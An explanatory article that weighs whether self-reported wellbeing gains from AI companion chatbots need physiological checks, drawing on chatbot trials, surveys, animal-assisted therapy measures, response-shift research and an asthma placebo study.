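# Do self-rated wellbeing gains from AI companion chatbots need physiological checks? What animal-assisted therapy research shows

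## The argument, the two practices and the measures

AI companions are chatbots that people use for company or emotional support. Most of the evidence that they help comes from self-ratings. Users answer a questionnaire about how lonely, anxious or stressed they feel, and researchers compare answers from before and after chatbot use, or between groups. Researchers who study animal-assisted therapy, in which a patient spends planned time with a trained animal, often add bodily measurements such as blood pressure or the hormone cortisol. Some readers conclude that chatbot researchers should do the same.

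Suppose a student in the first term of university chats with a supportive bot every day for two weeks. On a loneliness questionnaire scored from 20 to 80, the student's score falls from 50 beforehand to 43 on day 15. A sceptic is not convinced by the drop, because the student knew which activity the researchers had assigned, liked the bot, and may have wanted to give an encouraging answer. The sceptic asks for a blood pressure reading because the student can't change it to please the researchers.

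The student is invented, but the timetable comes from a real trial with 296 first-semester students at the University of British Columbia (UBC). UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) reports that participants completed a loneliness scale before the trial and again on day 15, and that the chatbot reduced loneliness no more than a one-sentence daily journal did. The sceptic's request is also realistic, because Proctor, Birmingham and colleagues (2026) recorded heart rate variability in a randomised comparison of chatbot and human conversation.

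### The two practices

Some companies sell chatbots specifically as companions. *Human 2.0?*, a review of AI and wellbeing, names Replika, XiaoIce and Chai, on which subscribers create virtual friends, romantic partners, mentors and counsellors. Other people confide in a general assistant such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence*, argue that this often happens by accident, as when someone asks for help with a tense email, starts to vent about the colleague who will receive it, and gets a sympathetic reply. They cite a nationally representative US survey in which about 25% of users had turned to AI for emotional support, and platform reports in which such exchanges made up roughly 3% of all interactions with ChatGPT and Claude.

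The term AI companion covers both uses but excludes physical robots, which dominate some related research. Socially assistive robots alone account for 23 of the 47 studies reviewed in *AI-Based Social Connection Interventions of Emerging Categories of Support for Older Adults* (Kim, Ren and colleagues, 2026).

Animal-assisted therapy usually involves dogs. *Guidance for protocol content and reporting of dog-assisted interventions* (Shoesmith, Ratschen and colleagues, 2026) collects extracts from trials that give a fair picture of the sessions. One protocol has 20 half-hour sessions over ten weeks. Patients and dogs greet each other for five minutes, spend twenty minutes on tasks that serve the aims of the therapy, such as climbing stairs, handling objects and working with the dog, and then say goodbye for five minutes, sometimes with food for the dog. In a programme for psychiatric patients,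 the group sat in a semicircle while the dog approached each person in turn, and each person then walked the dog around the room. A 15-minute warm-up came before 45 minutes of activities (massaging the dog, playing ball, training it and doing puzzles), and the therapists closed with five minutes of feedback.

Shoesmith and colleagues distinguish this kind of therapy from dog-assisted activities and dog-assisted education. Volunteers also run visiting programmes, where the handler may have less training and the visit need not serve a treatment goal. The literature uses these labels inconsistently. Gandenberger, Flynn and colleagues (2022), in *Molecular Biomarkers of Adult Human and Dog Stress during Canine-Assisted Interventions*, note that writers sometimes use "animal-assisted activities" and "animal-assisted therapies" for the whole field. "Animal-assisted therapy" can therefore include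 visits, provided the report distinguishes them from therapy when a result depends on the difference.

### Four meanings of wellbeing, and their scales

A person who feels "better" after either practice may be in a better mood, less stressed, less lonely, or more satisfied with life. Each of these has its own questionnaires, which also differ in the period they cover.

Momentary mood is how good or bad someone feels right now. The quickest way to measure it is a visual analogue scale, a line on which the person makes a mark. In *Anti-Stress, Behavioural and Magnetoencephalography Effects of an l-Theanine-Based Nutrient Drink*, a trial of a nutrient drink, participants rated how stressed they felt "right now" on a 100-millimetre line from "not at all" to "extremely", and the score was the distance from the low end to the mark. The same line can measure fatigue or anxiety with different words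 at the ends. Marking it takes seconds, so researchers can repeat the measure before and after every session.

The State-Trait Anxiety Inventory takes about ten minutes and has two halves of 20 items. In the state half, people rate how strongly statements such as "I feel nervous" apply at this moment, from 1 (not at all) to 4 (very much so). The trait half measures a lasting proneness to anxiety by asking how often they feel a certain way in general. Each half gives a total from 20 to 80, and higher scores mean more anxiety. Julian (2011), in *Measures of Anxiety*, warns that the trait half responds less to change, so many researchers use only the state half to follow people over time. A lower anxiety score straight after a chat or a dog visit reflects momentary mood.

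Stress refers both to a person's sense that demands exceed their ability to cope and to the body's reaction to those demands. The Perceived Stress Scale measures only the first. A sample item on Carnegie Mellon University's *Perceived Stress* page reads: "In the last month, how often have you felt nervous and 'stressed'?" The common version has ten items, each answered from 0 (never) to 4 (very often), so totals run from 0 to 40. Because the scale covers a month, a student who fills it in on day 15 of a trial is still describing the two weeks before the chatbot arrived. Momentary and monthly stress are related, but not closely enough to treat as the same thing. *Assessing the Effectiveness of a Solution-Focused Brief Therapy-Based Intervention on Exam Anxiety* cites a correlation of 0.68 between a visual analogue scale for stress and the Perceived Stress Scale.

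Loneliness is the feeling that one's relationships fall short of what one wants, which is different from being alone. *A Short Scale for Measuring Loneliness in Large Surveys* (Hughes, Waite and colleagues, 2004) compared loneliness scores with outward signs of isolation, such as marital status and living arrangements, among 2,182 older Americans. The two were related, but no single sign explained more than 5% of the variation in loneliness.

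Researchers usually measure loneliness with the UCLA Loneliness Scale. In its revised form, people rate 20 statements, such as "I lack companionship" and "There are people I can talk to", from 1 (never) to 4 (often). Researchers reverse the scores of the positively worded statements and add up all the scores, for a total from 20 to 80. Version 3 has the same range but turns the statements into questions. *Beyond contextual stressors*, a study of prison officers, gives "How often do you feel alone?" as an example.

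Hughes and colleagues shortened the scale for telephone surveys to three questions, on lacking companionship, feeling left out and feeling isolated. Each question has three possible answers, and totals range from 3 to 9. In a Chicago sample of 229 people, scores on the short version correlated at 0.82 with scores on the full scale. People often call the short version the UCLA three-item scale, as did Britain's Office for National Statistics (ONS) until it corrected the name in an August 2025 notice in *Measuring loneliness*.

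Chatbot researchers have used loneliness scales of several lengths. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas et al., 2024) used the three-question version before and after 15 minutes with a chatbot. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang et al., 2025) used an eight-statement version in a four-week trial. Raw changes on these scales are not comparable, because one point is a sixth of the possible range on the three-question version and a sixtieth on the full one.

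Life satisfaction is a person's judgement of their life as a whole, including work, health, money and family. On the Satisfaction With Life Scale, a standard measure, people rate five statements, such as "I am satisfied with my life", from 1 to 7, for a total between 5 and 35. Of the four meanings, life satisfaction is the furthest from how someone feels at the end of a conversation.

People can improve on one of these measures without improving on another. The Canadian students reported less negative mood after chatting with the bot than after journaling, but their loneliness did not change over two weeks of such chats.

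### The physiological markers

Six bodily measurements recur in this debate. Four (blood pressure, heart rate, heart rate variability and skin conductance) depend on the autonomic nervous system, the network of nerves that controls the heart, blood vessels and sweat glands without conscious effort. One branch of this system readies the body for effort and another slows it down. The other two measurements, cortisol and oxytocin, are hormones. Cortisol is released at the end of a chain of chemical signals from the brain to the adrenal glands above the kidneys, so its level changes well after the four autonomic measurements do.

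| Marker | What it measures | How researchers collect it | How quickly it responds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blood pressure | Force of the blood against the artery walls, at its peak with each heartbeat and at its lowest between beats | Inflatable cuff, usually on the upper arm | Seconds to a minute or so; a single cuff reading can take half a minute or longer |
| Heart rate | Heartbeats per minute | Electrodes on the chest, or an optical sensor on the finger or wrist | Within a few seconds |
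| Heart rate variability | Variation in the time between one heartbeat and the next | Usually the same sensors; chest electrodes are the most exact | Within seconds, but a standard short recording lasts five minutes |
| Skin conductance | How easily a weak electric current crosses the skin, which depends on sweat | Two electrodes on the fingers or palm | One to four seconds |
| Cortisol | Level of a hormone that rises after stress and also follows a daily rhythm | Usually saliva, on a swab or in a tube; also blood, urine or hair | Tens of minutes in saliva |
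| Oxytocin | Level of a hormone linked to touch and social bonding | Blood, saliva or urine | Minutes in blood; later in urine |

Blood pressure, heart rate, skin conductance and cortisol usually rise under stress, and heart rate variability usually falls. Researchers who expect a dog or a chatbot to calm people therefore look for the opposite pattern, or for a smaller reaction to something unpleasant, such as a medical procedure. Researchers who measure oxytocin generally expect friendly contact to raise it.

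Cortisol needs the most careful timing. Gandenberger and colleagues say the right time to take a saliva sample is 30 to 45 minutes after the stressful event or the intervention begins. For a dog visit that runs from 2:00 to 2:15 pm, that means sampling between 2:30 and 2:45. A sample taken at 2:15 would largely reflect what the patient was doing before the dog came in. Cortisol is also high soon after waking in the morning and declines towards night, so morning and afternoon samples from the same person can differ even if their stress hasn't changed. Exercise, food and drink shortly before the sample can also affect the reading.

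A physiological marker can check a self-rating only if it might measure the same thing. Stress is the clearest case because the body's reaction is part of what the word means. Carnegie Mellon University's *Perceived Stress Scale (PSS)* sheet lists elevated blood pressure among the correlates of high stress. Heart rate, heart rate variability, skin conductance and cortisol might also measure stress, but mostly as a reaction to something that has just happened. Resting blood pressure over many days comes closer to measuring a month of stress, as does cortisol in hair, which builds up over weeks as the hair grows.

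The fast markers only partly match momentary mood. They might measure how stirred up or calm a person is, but they are much weaker candidates for measuring whether the feeling is pleasant.

No marker in the table could measure loneliness directly, because none registers the gap between the relationships someone has and those they want. Hughes and colleagues found that scores on their three loneliness questions correlated with a short form of the Perceived Stress Scale at 0.44 in one sample and 0.40 in the other, so lonelier people tend to feel more stressed, with many exceptions. The stress marker that the sceptic in the opening case asked for could therefore check a loneliness score only indirectly. Oxytocin could at best indicate a response to social contact, and no marker in the table is a candidate for measuring life satisfaction.

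### The argument in six premises

The sceptic's reasoning sounds like a single thought, but it needs six separate claims.

1. The evidence that AI companions benefit people is mainly self-rated. Trials and surveys report changes on questionnaires like those above, and little else.
2. Self-ratings can improve without a real gain. People may answer to please the researchers, or report relief because they expected to feel it.
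3. Physiological markers escape that fault. Shoesmith and colleagues recommend them partly on this ground. Participants can see whether there is a dog in the room, so nobody can hide from them which treatment they are getting, and the guidance suggests heart rate variability or cortisol as measures "less susceptible to subjective interpretation".
4. Physiological markers track the same benefit that the self-ratings are supposed to capture. This is a separate claim from the one about bias. A bathroom scale is immune to politeness too, and nobody would use it to measure loneliness.
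5. Animal-assisted therapy shows that adding markers works. Researchers there have combined the two kinds of measurement for years, and on this view the combination has told them more than questionnaires alone would have.
6. The markers mean the same thing in chatbot use. A drop in heart rate while someone types to a chatbot has to carry the same meaning as a drop in heart rate while someone strokes a dog.

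The sceptic concludes from these six claims that a self-rated gain from an AI companion needs a physiological check before anyone relies on it. A milder conclusion, that physiological markers would be a useful addition in some studies, can still hold if a premise that the stronger one needs is false. The first two claims, about the evidence and its weakness, support only the need for some kind of check, which might be a better comparison group or a record of how often the student sees friends. The other four are needed to show that the check must be physiological, such as a blood pressure reading.

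## What self-ratings show about AI companions

Both the main trials of AI companions and the surveys of existing users rely mainly on self-ratings. People usually report feeling better straight after a conversation, but whether their ratings show a benefit weeks later depends heavily on what researchers compared the chatbot with. Several trials have found no lasting benefit, and some surveys link heavy use to lower wellbeing.

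### Relief after one conversation

The best-known evidence of short-term relief comes from *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, a series of experiments led by Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School. In one experiment, online participants spent 15 minutes chatting with a companion bot, chatting with another participant, watching YouTube or doing nothing. They rated their loneliness before and after on a scale with a maximum of 100. Average loneliness fell from 33.5 to 26.8 in the chatbot group, from 38.4 to 31.3 among people who talked to a human, and from 31.9 to 28.8 among YouTube viewers. It rose from 41.2 to 46.1 among people who did nothing.

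The chatbot's advantage over YouTube is less certain than it appears from these numbers. The analysis included only 54 people who used the chatbot and 37 who watched YouTube, and the paper tests each group's change separately. The chatbot group's change was statistically significant and the YouTube group's narrowly missed significance, but that does not establish that the two changes differ.

A larger experiment in the series gives stronger evidence because all 1,381 participants spent the 15 minutes with one of three chatbots, so time spent typing to a machine can't explain the differences in their ratings. The researchers gave the same model three sets of instructions to create a caring companion called Jessie, a formal assistant, and a bot that would help only with arithmetic, unit conversion and grammar. Loneliness fell by 8.7 points with Jessie and 2.1 points with the assistant, and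 rose by 0.5 points with the limited bot. Participants also rated how far the bot had made them feel heard, giving Jessie 71 out of 100, the assistant 25 and the limited bot 12.

The paper reports a difference of d = 0.50 between Jessie and the limited bot. An effect size (d) is usually the difference between two groups' averages divided by the spread of scores within the groups, but this one uses the spread of the changes in loneliness scores, which is smaller. Dividing by the spread of the scores themselves gives about 0.3, a fairly small effect.

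In a week-long trial in the same series, chatting with the bot reduced loneliness for a short time each day, but the effect did not build up over the week. The trial had 314 people rate their loneliness before and after a daily 15-minute chat, while another 362 only rated their loneliness once a day. Averaged over the week, the chatbot users' loneliness score was 36.6 before the chats and 30.7 after them. Scores fell gradually from day to day in both groups, and the gap between the chatbot users' after-chat scores and the other group's scores did not widen. The trial therefore does not show that daily users began each new conversation less lonely than they would have been without the chatbot.

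People's enjoyment of a chatbot can also fade. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, made five versions of an open model by altering its internal activity. The versions ranged from cold and formal to warm and relationship-seeking. The researchers randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to talk to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The warm versions left people in a slightly better mood than the cold ones, by 2.5 points out of 100 on average, but the difference shrank over the month. People also rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging in the first session, but only 4 points more by the twentieth, partly because they had come to like the cold versions more than they did at first.

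### What is left after several weeks

The clearest lasting gains come from two trials with a waiting list, in which the comparison group gets the chatbot only after the study ends. Cachia, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AI for Proactive Mental Health*, tested Flourish, an app whose chatbot, Sunnie, talks to students about their mood and suggests activities such as journaling or paying someone a compliment. They randomly assigned 486 undergraduates at three US institutions to the app or the waiting list. After six weeks, app users reported more positive mood than the waiting group (d = 0.33). Loneliness fell in both groups over the term, but slightly faster among app users. The groups did not differ significantly in negative mood, depression, anxiety or stress.

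The evidence for those gains is weak. Eight of the eleven outcomes in the paper's summary show a significant difference between the groups over time, with p-values from 0.013 to 0.040. (A p-value is the probability of a difference at least that large if the app had no effect.) Testing many outcomes makes chance findings more likely. A common remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the usual threshold of 0.05 by the number of tests, and none of the eight results would meet that stricter threshold. Two of the authors work for the company that makes Flourish, and De Freitas, another author, advises it and holds shares. The authors acknowledge that, without an active comparison group, they cannot rule out that students were responding to a general sense of support or to what they thought the researchers wanted.

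In *Attachment, loneliness, and social support as moderators*, published in July 2026, Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues found larger and longer-lasting gains. Their trial assigned 977 distressed university students in Israel to group therapy, a waiting list or Kai, a chatbot that combines open conversation with exercises from several kinds of therapy. On a five-question wellbeing index, Kai users' average score rose from 54.9 to 61.4 over 12 weeks and was still 61.0 three months later. The waiting group's score fell from 53.0 to 50.4 and then to 49.3. Kai users also reported higher life satisfaction and less anxiety than both other groups, at the end of the programme and at the follow-up.

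Part of Kai's advantage came from the other students getting worse. Anxiety scores fell by 0.9 points among Kai users and rose by 1.2 points on the waiting list, so the rise accounts for more than half of the gap. Anxiety rose by the same amount in group therapy, a surprisingly poor result for therapy. About a third of the students missed the three-month follow-up. The researchers measured loneliness at the start to see who would benefit most, but they did not report it as an outcome, so the trial doesn't show that Kai made anyone less lonely.

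Chatbots have done less well when the comparison group also had something to do. The UBC trial found the chatbot no better than a one-sentence journal. A third group of students in the trial texted a randomly chosen first-year student every day, and only that group became less lonely. *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness* (Petrova, 2026) reports that both texting groups exchanged about eight to ten messages a day and that the bot expressed more empathy than the human partners.

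*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) criticizes this trial because the human pairs had met briefly in person beforehand and because it is unclear whether the bot remembered earlier conversations. The in-person meeting weakens only the comparison between the bot and a human. Poor memory would also matter for the comparison with journaling, because a bot that remembered more might have helped more. Petrova adds that most of the students were not very lonely to begin with, which left little room for improvement, but the students who texted a peer had no more room and still improved.

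In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) tested a commercial companion for longer. They assigned 183 people to spend at least ten minutes a day for three weeks either chatting with Replika or playing word games such as Wordle. Participants filled in the 20-item UCLA loneliness scale four times and uploaded timed screenshots to prove they had done the task. Among the 155 who finished, the groups did not differ significantly in loneliness or in social health, an 18-item measure of how people feel about their relationships and community. But with fewer than 80 people per group, the trial could reliably detect only a difference of about d = 0.45 or more, so it does not rule out a small benefit.

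The trial also suggests that asking people whether a chatbot has helped them can produce a different result from asking how they are and comparing the groups. Participants who saw Replika as more humanlike were much more likely to say it had helped their social interactions and their relationships with family and friends, but they scored no higher on the social health scale.

Kirk and colleagues had enough participants to detect much smaller effects. They combined questionnaires on depression, anxiety and general wellbeing into a score for emotional health, and those on loneliness and social connection into a score for social health. After four weeks, users of the warm and cold versions had the same emotional health, with a margin of error of 0.05 standard deviations either way, and did not differ significantly in social health. People assigned to discuss emotional topics ended with slightly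 worse emotional health, by 0.06 standard deviations, than people who discussed British politics. Everyone in these comparisons used an AI model, so the comparisons cannot show whether using one is better than using none.

*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial with 2,302 people in Britain. Of those who discussed their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o in a single 20-minute conversation, 75% later said they had followed its advice. Their long-term wellbeing did not differ significantly from that of people who had a casual conversation.

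In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks, varying the format (text, neutral voice or expressive voice) and the topic. Loneliness and socialising with other people both fell slightly, but the study had no group without a chatbot, and the researchers note that holidays or the season could explain both changes. The comparisons between formats and topics are more informative. Allowing for time spent chatting, people in the two voice groups ended slightly less lonely than text users. People who discussed a set personal topic each day, such as what they were grateful for, ended slightly lonelier than people who chose their own topics.

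| Trial | Length | Comparison | Lasting result on self-ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cachia and colleagues | 6 weeks | Waiting list | Small gains in positive mood and loneliness; none in depression or anxiety |
| Shoshani and colleagues | 12 weeks, then 3 months | Waiting list; group therapy | Gains in wellbeing, life satisfaction and anxiety |
| UBC | 2 weeks | Daily journal; texting a peer | Loneliness no lower than with a journal; only peer texting reduced it |
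| Guingrich and Graziano | 3 weeks | Word games | No significant difference in loneliness or social health |
| Kirk and colleagues | 4 weeks | Colder versions of the same AI | No significant difference in emotional or social health |
| Luettgau and colleagues | One 20-minute conversation | Casual conversation | No significant difference in wellbeing |
| Fang and colleagues | 4 weeks | Other chatbot formats and topics | Small differences in both directions |

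Chatbot users did better than people on waiting lists, but mostly no better than people given another activity or another kind of conversation. The choice of comparison group may not fully explain this pattern, because the chatbots also differed. Flourish and Kai are wellbeing programmes with exercises, and Flourish encourages users to spend time with other people, whereas Replika and the UBC bot mainly offered company. The two kinds of chatbot might differ in how much they help, and none of these trials tests both against the same comparison group. *Human-like conversational agents as social partners*, a review from July 2026, also separates the two kinds. It rates the evidence for short-term symptom relief from structured therapeutic chatbots as stronger, and the evidence that companion chatbots reduce loneliness as still emerging.

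Pooled trials have not settled whether AI companions reduce loneliness in older people. *Effectiveness of AI-based conversational and socially assistive agents in older adults* combined three randomised trials with loneliness scores, covering 190 people. The average effect was a reduction of 0.67, on much the same scale as d, but the margin of error ran from a reduction of 2.57 to an increase of 1.23, so the true effect could be a very large benefit or a serious harm. The review also covers robots, so even a precise average might not apply to a chatbot on a screen.

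Loneliness questionnaires can register a drop within a few weeks when people get certain kinds of help. The UBC students who texted a peer are one of many examples. *Are loneliness interventions effective for reducing loneliness?* (2025) pooled 122 randomised trials of attempts to reduce loneliness and found an average short-term effect of −0.50.

Self-ratings don't always favour the product. UBC students who spent two weeks with an ideally supportive bot reported less negative mood after chatting but no less loneliness, which suggests that liking the bot or wanting to please the researchers isn't enough to lower a loneliness score. Their answers could still have been biased. For example, a bias of equal size in the chatbot and journal groups would cancel out in the comparison. But the study does show that researchers can get unwelcome results from questionnaires alone.

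### Heavier and lonelier users

Surveys of people who already use AI companions are less encouraging than the trials. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) studied Character.AI, where people chat with invented characters, in *The Rise of AI Companions*. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) summarises the results from 1,131 users. Among people with few friends and relatives to confide in, intense users had lower wellbeing, especially if they had come mainly for companionship, although intense use had at first appeared to go with higher wellbeing. People who were more willing to share sensitive personal information with the chatbot also tended to have lower wellbeing.

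A survey taken at a single moment cannot show whether heavy chatbot use or low wellbeing came first. Someone who has just lost a partner may feel worse, confide in a chatbot more and see fewer people, all because of the loss. Heavy use would then go with low wellbeing even if the chatbot had no effect or helped a little.

Following people over time helps, but only to a limited extent. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again about a year later. How intensely people used chatbots at the start did not directly predict their later wellbeing. However, intense users tended to remain so, and people who used chatbots intensely at the second survey had lower wellbeing, even after adjusting for their wellbeing a year earlier. These users also spent less time with others in person, which accounted for most of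 the link.

The paper interprets this as support for displacement, the idea that time with a chatbot replaces time with people. But the final step of the analysis takes chatbot use, in-person contact and wellbeing all from the second survey, so people may also have lost touch with friends during the year and then turned to the chatbot. Nearly two thirds of the original users did not take part in that survey. Each indirect link between chatbot use and lower wellbeing was also small, at about 0.02 or 0.03 standard deviations.

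In another year-long study, the results depended on the questionnaire. Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, surveyed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries. On a single question about emotional isolation, increased social chatbot use predicted increased loneliness. On a broader and more stable measure of social connection, people who felt less connected later used chatbots more, but chatbot use did not significantly predict a loss of connection. Folk and Dunn call their analyses exploratory and advise against strong conclusions. In *Perceived support from AI chatbots and loneliness among higher vocational college students*, students who felt more supported by chatbots tended to be less lonely at the next survey. But they also tended to become more anxious about social situations, and that anxiety predicted more loneliness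 later.

Random assignment does not remove the problem if participants choose how much to use the chatbot. Fang and colleagues found that people who spent more time on ChatGPT each day ended the month lonelier and socialised less. Shoshani and colleagues, by contrast, found that students who sent Kai more messages improved more. The loneliest students wrote about twice as many words a week as the least lonely and had larger reductions in anxiety. Neither team assigned people to heavy or light use, so unhappy people may have sought out more conversation in the first trial, and students who were already improving may have found it easier to keep going in the second.

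The surveys therefore give reason to worry about some users, particularly those with few other people to talk to, but they do not show that companions cause the harm. They also suggest that people who like a chatbot do not always report doing well.

### What the researchers recorded besides questionnaires

None of the trials in the table reports a bodily measurement such as blood pressure or cortisol. Several do record behaviour, which can be used to check self-ratings without physiological measurements.

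Kirk and colleagues included a behavioural measure to counter bias in self-reports. At the end of the study, participants could choose to say goodbye to the AI, which took extra time, and 44% did so. They had reported much more sadness about conversations ending than those who left without a goodbye (65.6 against 35.9 out of 100). This match between behaviour and questionnaire makes it more plausible that the reported attachment was real. Participants were about twice as likely to say goodbye after a month of conversations as after a single one, but the researchers had not randomly assigned people to these two schedules.

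In the UBC trial, participants' behaviour after the study was consistent with the loneliness scores. Petrova reports that a third of the students in the human group exchanged contact details with their partner, while very few chatbot users kept talking to the bot.

Chat logs can also show that people use chatbots differently from how they say they do. In the Character.AI survey that Stanford HAI describes, just under 12% of users named companionship as their main reason for using the service. But slightly more than half described their chatbot with terms such as "friend" or "romantic partner", and over 80% of the chat sessions that 244 users donated focused on emotional and social support. A researcher who relied on the question about motives would have greatly underestimated how many people used the chatbots for company.

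The most useful record missing from this research is one of users' contact with other people. Fang and colleagues measured socialising with a questionnaire, and Zhang and colleagues asked people how much time they spent with others in person. The claim that chatbots displace friends therefore rests on self-ratings as much as the claim that they relieve loneliness. A log of calls, messages and meetings would test the displacement claim much more directly than a blood pressure reading.

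## When a self-rating of wellbeing can be wrong

The sceptic's second premise, that self-ratings can improve without a real gain, is true. But self-ratings can mislead in several ways, and measuring blood pressure would help with only some of them.

The student whose loneliness score fell from 50 to 43 after two weeks with a chatbot may be just as lonely as before. The student may have given more cheerful answers out of politeness, or after guessing what the researchers hoped to find. Psychologists call this a demand effect, and medical researchers usually call it response bias.

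The student may instead feel less lonely because they expected the chatbot to help, or because they received some attention as a study participant. This relief is real, but the chatbot's particular replies did not cause it. Another activity that sounded equally promising might have worked just as well.

Or the conversations may really have eased the student's loneliness without making the student's life any better. A student who enjoys chatting every evening may have stopped going out with classmates. The score would then reflect the feeling correctly, but it would be a mistake to read it as a sign that the student was settling in.

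### Changes in how people use the scale

People can also change how they use a scale between questionnaires, which researchers call response shift. *Response shift results of quantitative research using patient-reported outcome measures* describes three forms. In recalibration, a person's standards change. *Patient-Reported Outcomes Measurement in Radiation Oncology* gives the example of a patient who rated his pain 8 out of 10 before radiotherapy and 5 afterwards. He later decided the 8 should have been a 6, which cuts the improvement from three points to one. In reprioritization, some parts of a broad concept such as quality of life come to matter more than others. In reconceptualization, the person redefines the concept.

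Redefinition is a particular risk with AI companions. A student who rates the statement "I lack companionship" before the trial is probably thinking of people. Two weeks later, the student may count the chatbot as a companion, so the score can fall even if nothing else about their feelings or friendships has changed.

Response shift can also hide a benefit. *Response shift in patient-reported outcomes* traces the term to a 1979 study by Howard and colleagues. People in the study rated themselves as more dogmatic after training meant to make them less so, yet in interviews they called the training helpful. Howard's team suspected that participants' standard for what counted as dogmatic had changed. An AI companion could similarly raise loneliness scores if users got used to instant, patient replies and began to judge their friends by them. Chatbots that teach users about anxiety or low mood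 could also change the standard users rate themselves by. *Testing for response shift in treatment evaluation of change in self‐reported psychopathology* notes that such teaching can alter how psychiatric patients view their symptoms.

Howard's team proposed a remedy called the then-test. After the programme, people rate how they are now and how they were before it, so that they use the same standard for both answers. But the second answer depends on memory, and a participant who wants to please the researchers can exaggerate how bad things used to be.

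Nobody knows how common response shift is among chatbot users. *Response shifting*, a review from June 2026, covers 14 health studies that used interviews and similar methods. In all 14, researchers inferred that response shift had occurred, but they had set out to examine it, mostly in people whose health or treatment had changed a great deal.

### What a bodily measurement could expose

Bodily measurements are most useful for detecting polite answers. If the student reports feeling calm while their heart rate and skin conductance stay high, researchers have a reason to doubt the report. This check works for stress and partly for mood, but not for loneliness. Bodily measurements might also reveal recalibration on a stress scale, because blood pressure doesn't depend on what the student now means by "very stressed".

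Physiological markers are much less help in separating the effect of the chatbot's replies from that of expectation, because a student who expects to feel calmer may become physically calmer too. Researchers need a comparison group doing something that participants expect to help just as much. Markers also can't show that a student has stopped seeing friends, since a person can be relaxed while spending the evening alone with a chatbot.

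### The same chatbot with a different label

An experiment in Hong Kong shows how much a rating can depend on what people believe about the chatbot. Keung and So (2025), in *Attitudes towards AI counseling*, had 110 adults discuss a personal problem for 50 minutes with a counselling chatbot built on GPT-4. They told half that the counsellor was human, and made this believable by slowing the chatbot's replies to a person's reading and typing speed. Afterwards, participants rated the support from 1 to 10 on five questions, including whether they felt "heard, understood and respected".

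People who believed they had talked to a human rated the support 7.12 on average. After learning that the counsellor was an AI, they rated the same conversation 6.61. The group that had known from the start gave an average rating of 6.34. The initial gap between the groups was about half a standard deviation, so knowing the counsellor was an AI had a moderate effect on the ratings.

Some of the drop after the revelation could reflect annoyance at the deception. It could also reflect a tendency to rate lower the second time, since nobody rated the support twice without a revelation in between. The label is a more likely explanation, because the group that was never deceived also gave low ratings.

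Keung and So interpret the difference as a bias against AI. That may be right for questions about whether the counsellor's approach was suitable, since the advice was the same. It is less convincing for the question about being heard, because a person who finds out that nobody was listening has learned something relevant to that question and may be correcting their answer.

Participants changed their minds about the chatbot after the revelation, but their ratings of their own stress stayed about the same. In the group that expected a human, average stress about the chosen problem fell from 6.42 to 5.75 over the session. It was 5.64 after the revelation, which was not a significant change from 5.75. This is some reassurance for trials that ask about wellbeing instead of satisfaction. But the experiment had no group without a chat, so it cannot show that the chatbot caused the fall in stress.

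An earlier experiment is less reassuring, because labeling a chatbot's messages as human or computer-written affected people's ratings of their own stress. In *Can a Chatbot Comfort Humans?* (2021), people rated their stress before and after each interaction with a simpler chatbot over three days. Those who believed a human had written the messages had the best results, while those who knew a computer had produced them did worst, behind even a group that received no support.

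In both experiments, knowing that the support came from an AI lowered the ratings, whereas the sceptic worries that ratings are too high. The direction of the bias in a real trial probably depends on the comparison group. Students with a chatbot may expect to benefit more than students on a waiting list do, which would inflate the chatbot's apparent benefit. They may also expect to benefit less than students who are texting a person, which would shrink it.

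### Feeling better without breathing better

The sceptic's best example is an asthma study, *Active Albuterol or Placebo, Sham Acupuncture, or No Intervention in Asthma* (Wechsler, Kelley and colleagues, 2011). It tested four conditions on the same patients: an inhaler with albuterol, a drug that opens the airways; a seemingly identical inhaler without the drug; fake acupuncture; and no treatment. The 39 patients who finished went through all four conditions three times, in random order each time, for a total of 12 visits. At each visit, the researchers repeatedly measured how much air the patient could force out in one second, a standard test of lung function. Patients also rated their improvement from 0 (none) to 10 (complete), which the researchers converted to a percentage.

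| Condition | Average rise in lung function | Average self-rated improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Albuterol inhaler | 20.1% | 50% |
| Placebo inhaler | 7.5% | 45% |
| Fake acupuncture | 7.3% | 46% |
| No treatment | 7.1% | 21% |

Only the drug, albuterol, improved lung function more than no treatment did. Patients reported more improvement with the drug or either placebo than with no treatment, but their ratings did not reliably differ between the drug and the placebos. A researcher who had only the ratings could have concluded that fake acupuncture treats asthma about as well as albuterol.

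The trial does not establish whether patients on placebo felt better or were being polite. Wechsler and colleagues think politeness is unlikely, because untreated patients also reported some improvement when they had no reason to expect any. But the scale could not record worsening, so ordinary ups and downs would produce a positive average even without treatment. Politeness could still explain part of the further 24 or 25 points that patients reported on placebo. The lung test showed that the placebos had not opened the airways, but it could not show whether patients felt relief.

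Other lung patients have reported differences that the lung test did not detect. In *Is nebulized saline a placebo in COPD?*, people with chronic lung disease inhaled salt water through one of two nebulizer systems, one of which served as the placebo. Lung function did not improve with either, but patients using the active system became less breathless, from 3.9 to 3.0 on a seven-point scale, while those using the placebo system barely changed. The active group also reported significantly more symptom relief.

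### Whether loneliness has a counterpart to lung function

The asthma trial is persuasive because lung function matters regardless of how the patient feels. *Study Examines the Placebo Response in Patients With Asthma*, a US government summary, lists two goals for asthma treatment: improving lung function and relieving distress. A patient who feels fine with narrowed airways is still in danger and may put off taking a drug that works.

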